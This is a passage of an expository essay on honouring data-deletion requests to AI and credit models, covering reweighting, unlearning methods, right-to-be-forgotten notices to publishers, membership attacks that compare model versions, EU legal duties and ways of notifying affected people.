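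Refusal should be the last option because it leaves the whole burden on the requester, possibly for good. It is easiest to defend when the request is a preference that the provider can't satisfy without making the service worse for others, such as one user's wish to change a whole team's definitions. A provider can also refuse one method and offer another, such as a narrower filter instead of a block on a whole name. But if a deletion request is valid and no legal exception applies, the provider should delete the data even if this could harm other people, and do the extra work to reduce that harm.

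### Walter's request

Suppose Walter is one of the 25 wealthy older people who want the lender to delete their data. The lender can't limit his request to his own account, because he wants his record removed from the model weights used for every applicant. It can still protect Ruth by retraining the model and counting each of the 25 remaining wealthy older people twice. With the 50 who are not wealthy, that makes the equivalent of 100 people, half of them wealthy, so her estimate should return to about 50%.

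This repair has a small cost in precision. If w is the weight of each record, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information is roughly

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (25 × 2² + 50 × 1²) ≈ 67.

So the lender's 75 records on older people are worth about 67, compared with 100 before anyone left. If the 25 requests arrive evenly over a month and the lender retrains at the end, the average wait is about two weeks.

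The repair works badly if 48 of the 50 wealthy older people leave. The remaining two would each need a weight of 25, and the lender's 52 records on older people would be only about as informative as eight equally weighted ones. Training would also use those two people's details 25 times as often, so the model might well memorize them. The lender should recruit new volunteers or stop using the model for older applicants until it has enough data. Either would cost it money, but refusing Walter's request would put the burden of the lender's data shortage on him.

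The hardest case is a model that is too expensive to retrain. The experiment on right-wing men by Orsingher and colleagues shows what a provider might then have to choose between. Their method, FAUN, nearly eliminated the bias against strangers but deleted less than retraining did. The model answered 74.91% of questions about the deleted men correctly before deletion, 34.83% after FAUN and 17.20% after retraining, so FAUN removed

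(74.91 − 34.83) / (74.91 − 17.20) ≈ 69%

of what deletion should have removed, and left the men about 31% unforgotten. People who asked for nothing paid as well. On a general test of reasoning about images, the model's score fell by more than a quarter, and most of the rival methods did even worse.

With MIU, which the researchers adapted from image classification, the model's answers about the deleted men were no better than guesses, and the bias gap was 13.62, less than half of the retrained model's. But MIU only works if each person's group is known. It also did worse than the original model on a test of whether the deleted data still left traces in the model's behavior, so an attacker might still work out that a man had been in the training data. If Walter were one of these men, the better method for him would depend on whether he was more afraid of people learning his salary or learning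 that he was in the data at all.

A provider in this position could reasonably use FAUN as a stopgap, with a filter to block questions about the deleted men, and then retrain with new weights when it next builds a model. The model would retain some information about the men for a few months, but other people would not be subjected to a biased model in the meantime. If the provider never intended to retrain, that information would stay in the model permanently for the sake of fairness to others, and the men would bear a burden that the provider took on when it trained on their data. A regulator might accept this if full deletion were infeasible, but the provider should have to prove that it is. The more sensitive the remaining details are, the stronger the case for withdrawing the model.

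## What to tell the people affected

People can object to a change only if they know about it, but explaining the change can expose the person who requested it. Suppose a dentist named Anna Berg complains about a false claim that she was convicted of fraud, and a chatbot provider blocks her name at her request. An accountant with the same name then gets an error message when she asks the chatbot for help with her CV. Telling the accountant the full reason would help her contest the block, but it would also spread the story that the dentist wanted to stop.

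Withholding the reason doesn't reliably protect the requester either. When ChatGPT broke off at "David Mayer" without giving a reason, people online decided that David Mayer de Rothschild was behind it, although he denied making a request. Search engines have had a similar problem since 2014, and regulators and courts have ruled on it.

### What Google told website owners

In May 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, which is known as delisting. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it.

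In July 2014, Google began telling website owners which of their pages it had delisted, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webmaster Tools Now Notifying Webmasters Of Right To Be Forgotten Removals* (2014). Such a notice can identify the requester without naming them. If a local newspaper learns that Google has delisted its report on a shopkeeper's bankruptcy, the editor can probably guess who asked.

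Google told European regulators that the notices made its removals transparent and helped it correct mistakes. Information from website owners had led it to restore some results, according to Fortune (2014). Publishers also want to know when a search engine hides their work. In *Venkat’s Blog Post Unjustly Removed from Google Search Results*, the American law professor Eric Goldman argues that the removals affecting his blog are probably all wrongful. He might never have learned of them without a notice.

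A notice could undo the delisting for the requester. Fortune describes someone who objected to a 2002 story about a US Federal Trade Commission case, after which a new article brought the case up again. Google removes only the links that people object to, so the requester would have had to make another request.

Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, in March 2020. Most of the fine was for telling website owners which links Google had removed from its search results, and the rest was for failing to remove two results properly. IMY's *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020) explains that a website owner who knew which link was gone could republish the page at a new address, and Google would then show it again. Google's request form also warned people that Google would tell the website, which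 could put them off asking. The authority ordered Google to stop informing website owners unless the requester had agreed, according to IAPP's *Swedish DPA fines Google in RTBF case*.

In November 2020, a Stockholm court upheld the 50 million kronor part of the fine that covered the notices and cut the rest from 25 million to 2 million. Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* quotes the court's reasoning. The court did not see how the notices could help Google detect abusive requests, because Google sent them only after it had removed a result. It also held that once Google has granted a removal, the person's interest in privacy generally outweighs Google's interest in telling the website. Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC concerning data processing* records that a further appeal left the 50 million in place and that Sweden's highest administrative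 court declined to hear the case in December 2022. IAPP's *Google ends publisher notifications of 'right to be forgotten' content removal* (2024) reports that Google stopped notifying publishers about these removals.

The court's point about timing is weak, since a mistake can be corrected after a removal as well as before it, and Google said it had done so. The privacy argument is much stronger. If five removals in 100 are mistakes, notifying every website exposes 95 people with valid requests in order to catch the five.

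European guidance agrees. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, an organization that has published someone's data and must erase them has to take reasonable steps to tell others who reuse the data. A newspaper may therefore have to inform a search engine, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) find no duty for the search engine to inform the newspaper, and no legal basis for routinely notifying websites of delistings. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, had objected to a draft. Its *Response to draft EDPB Guidelines on the right to be forgotten* (2020) pointed to another EU law, which lets a business inspect the complaint that led a search engine to delist its website. The board kept its position, and its *Search engine delisting* (2026) repeats that search engines generally needn't contact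 the website.

David Erdos, a Cambridge legal scholar whose research the Swedish authority used in court, argues for a middle course in *Disclosure, Exposure and the ʻRight to be Forgottenʼ after Google Spain*. He says a search engine could disclose a removal when this is reasonably necessary to check whether the decision was lawful, with safeguards against other uses. It could also give researchers protected access to its removals, so that the public learns the overall pattern without learning who asked. An AI provider could do the same with its filters, for instance by letting an independent reviewer see the dentist's request when the accountant complains.

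Google also showed searchers a general notice that "some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe". A notice like this protects requesters only if it also appears for names that nobody has asked to delist. Otherwise, anyone who sees it learns that somebody complained.

### What two versions of a model reveal

A provider can also expose the person who requested a deletion, even without writing a notice, by giving people access to the model from both before and after the deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) was the first study of this leak.

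Suppose an attacker has a patient's record and wants to know whether she withdrew it from a clinic's training data. He runs the record through the old and new versions of the clinic's model. Models tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. If the old version assigns her diagnosis a probability of 97% and the new one only 71%, while the figures for other patients have barely changed, she probably asked for her record to be deleted.

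To make this judgment systematically, the attacker trains a separate attack model. He builds imitations of the clinic's model, deletes known records from them and records how the outputs change. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) writes the attack model's input as

F(x) = (M_o(x), M_u(x)),

where x is the patient's record, M_o is the original model and M_u is the model after unlearning. The attack model turns these two sets of probabilities into a guess about whether the record was in the training data.

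On five real datasets, comparing the model before and after a deletion often worked better than an ordinary membership attack, which examines only one model. The advantage was greatest for models that handle new records about as well as the ones they trained on. One version of such a model reveals little about its training data, but comparing two versions can still expose a deletion. The attack also worked in tests where the researchers deleted several records together, produced a series of updated models, or added new records at the same time. Deleting records in batches may make one person harder to pick out, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay hidden.

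The study proposed four defenses. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, mentions three: making the model's probabilities less sharp, publishing its answer without the probabilities, and differential privacy. Withholding the probabilities turned out to be insufficient. In 2022, Lu and colleagues could still identify deleted records by making small changes to a record and comparing the answers from the model's two versions.

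People who keep their data in the model are at risk too. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), three standard attacks detected remaining records slightly better after a deletion than before it. An attack that compared the model before and after the deletion did much better than any of the three.

These results matter most for providers that let people download model weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch off the old version when the new one is ready, although users may have saved some of the old answers. A provider that releases weights can't recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, so it should avoid releasing a new version that differs from the last one only by a few deletions.

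A careless notice can make the attack's flags far more reliable. Suppose an attack flags 90% of deleted records and 1% of the others. If ten of 10,000 people have withdrawn, it flags nine of them along with about 100 people who haven't, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Now suppose the provider announces that one member of a particular 20-person team has withdrawn. Within that team, the attack has a 90% chance of flagging the person who withdrew and flags an average of 0.19 of the other 19 people, so about 83% of its flags are correct.

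A rejected loan applicant might have a good reason to want the same comparison, because running her application through both versions would show whether retraining changed her result. An independent auditor could run it for her and report only the outcome, so the lender would not have to give the public access to both models.

### Who has a legal right to know

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases someone's data to inform each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The UK Biobank's email to researchers about participants who had withdrawn is this kind of notice.

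A loan applicant affected by the retrained model is not a recipient, because she never received anyone's record. Someone who read ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen has a better case for being one, because the chatbot disclosed his name and family details to them. OpenAI would still have to work out who had seen the story.

Other GDPR provisions do apply to the applicant. If a machine alone makes an important decision about her, Articles 13 to 15 require the company to tell her so and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. But these articles concern how the company uses her own data, and they don't clearly entitle her to learn that someone else's data have been removed. The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

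Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or similar system, unless it is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The analyst's colleague would not learn from this that the assistant is using someone else's definition.

Article 86 is more useful to the applicant. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, the article also covers decisions by a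 loan officer who relies on a model's score.

It is less clear when she can use this right. The AI Act's remaining provisions began to apply on August 2, 2026, except those lawmakers had postponed, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies already. But the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, which may make the right hard to enforce.

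Even after December 2027, the amended Act won't cover many older systems. It applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Retraining the same model on slightly fewer records might well not count as a change in design.

An explanation may also leave out what the applicant most wants to know. The lender could truthfully tell her that the model gave weight to her income and self-employment, without mentioning that last month's version would have approved her. None of these duties clearly requires the lender to tell her that retraining changed the result.

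### Four forms of notice

Providers probably need to tell people more than the law requires, because users often don't notice changes on their own. ChatGPT's name filter went largely unnoticed for more than a year, and the shared assistant's mistakes usually looked like ordinary answers.

| Form of notice | Who learns of the change | How it could expose the requester | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
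| Public change log | Anyone who looks | It gives a name or other identifying details | Users may never read it |
| Aggregate report | Mostly regulators, researchers and reporters | The reported group is very small | Individuals can't tell whether they are affected |
| Notice in the answer | The person using the system | Few colleagues could have made the request | It doesn't reach people whom others use the system to judge |
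| Individual notice | Someone whose decision changed | The recipient already knows who left | It requires an earlier result to compare |

A change log suits changes to a chatbot's default behavior, which affect everyone. An entry could read:

> July 6: At our chief executive's request, we have told the assistant to treat news reports on political topics as possibly biased. This change applies to all users. The old and new instructions are below.

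Publishing the exact instructions lets outsiders test them, as reporters did with Grok's prompts. Those tests are good evidence that publishing the instructions can make a provider easier to check, but they don't show that ordinary users read the prompts or changed how they used Grok.

The example names the chief executive because people who try to change what a chatbot tells everyone about politics have a weaker claim to anonymity than people who delete their own data. The public has good reason to know if a company's owner, or an activist with a legal settlement, has shaped the answers, but no comparable reason to know that Anna Berg complained about a lie. A log of name filters should include how the filters work and how to report a mistaken block, but not the names themselves, because a published list would identify people with something to hide or correct.

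For deletions, an aggregate report can reveal effects that no individual could detect:

> From July to September, we removed about 1,200 people's records and retrained our credit model. The approval rate for applicants over 65 fell from 41% to 38%. When we retrained on unchanged data, the rate moved by less than one point. We are reviewing refusals in this group.

The comparison with unchanged data is essential to rule out random variation in training. Google has published similar research on delisting. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, by Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, analyzes 3.2 million web addresses that people asked Google to delist, and anonymizes the requesters who made the most requests. An AI provider would also have to report what happened to other people's results, which a count of requests doesn't show.

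Such a report should combine or leave out very small groups. It should also round its figures, because a reader could otherwise subtract one report's figures from the next's. If a village's total deletions rise from 41 to 42, and only one family has moved away, the neighbors can guess whose records the provider removed.

In a shared assistant, the most useful place for a notice is the answer itself. The analyst's colleague could see:

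> There were 2 patients in the past 12 months, which is how a colleague defined "last year." For the calendar year, the count is 0.

This tells him what he needs when he might otherwise act on the wrong figure. But if only two people use the assistant, the phrase "set by a colleague" could identify the analyst. It is usually better for the assistant to leave that phrase out and still give both counts. An owner label in memory can help the system decide whose preference applies without showing the owner's name to everyone. If he wants to change the definition for the whole team, he can ask an administrator, who can contact the analyst.

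The same approach works for a blocked name. The provider could replace the bare error with a message telling the accountant that the system can't discuss certain names, that this may be due to a privacy request, a legal rule or a mistake, and that she can ask for a review. To protect the dentist, the provider should use the same wording for every blocked name, including names blocked by accident.

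A loan applicant never sees the lender's model, so a notice in its output won't reach her. If retraining reverses a decision with serious consequences, the lender should write to her:

> In May, our system estimated that you would qualify for a loan. We have since updated the system, and it now estimates that you would not. The information we hold about you has not changed. A member of staff will review your case before we decide. You can add information or ask for an explanation.

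The letter doesn't mention a deletion, and normally it shouldn't. Chance in training may have changed her result, so blaming another person's request could be false as well as indiscreet. She also doesn't need to know about the deletion to challenge the decision. If she appeals, an auditor can examine the cause without telling her who made the request.

To send these letters, the lender has to keep people's earlier results, but not the old model. The letters can't reach someone who applies for the first time after the retraining, because she has no earlier result. The lender can protect her only by checking for fragile predictions before it decides.

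The lender also has to decide which changes to write to people about. In the experiment on census data, removing one man's record changed about 2% of predictions. At that rate, a single retraining would change about 600 predictions for a lender with 30,000 people on file, most of them about people who aren't seeking a loan. The lender should write first to those with a pending application, a provisional offer or advice they may be following. The applicant who is spending a year raising her income to $50,000 needs to know immediately if that will no longer be enough.
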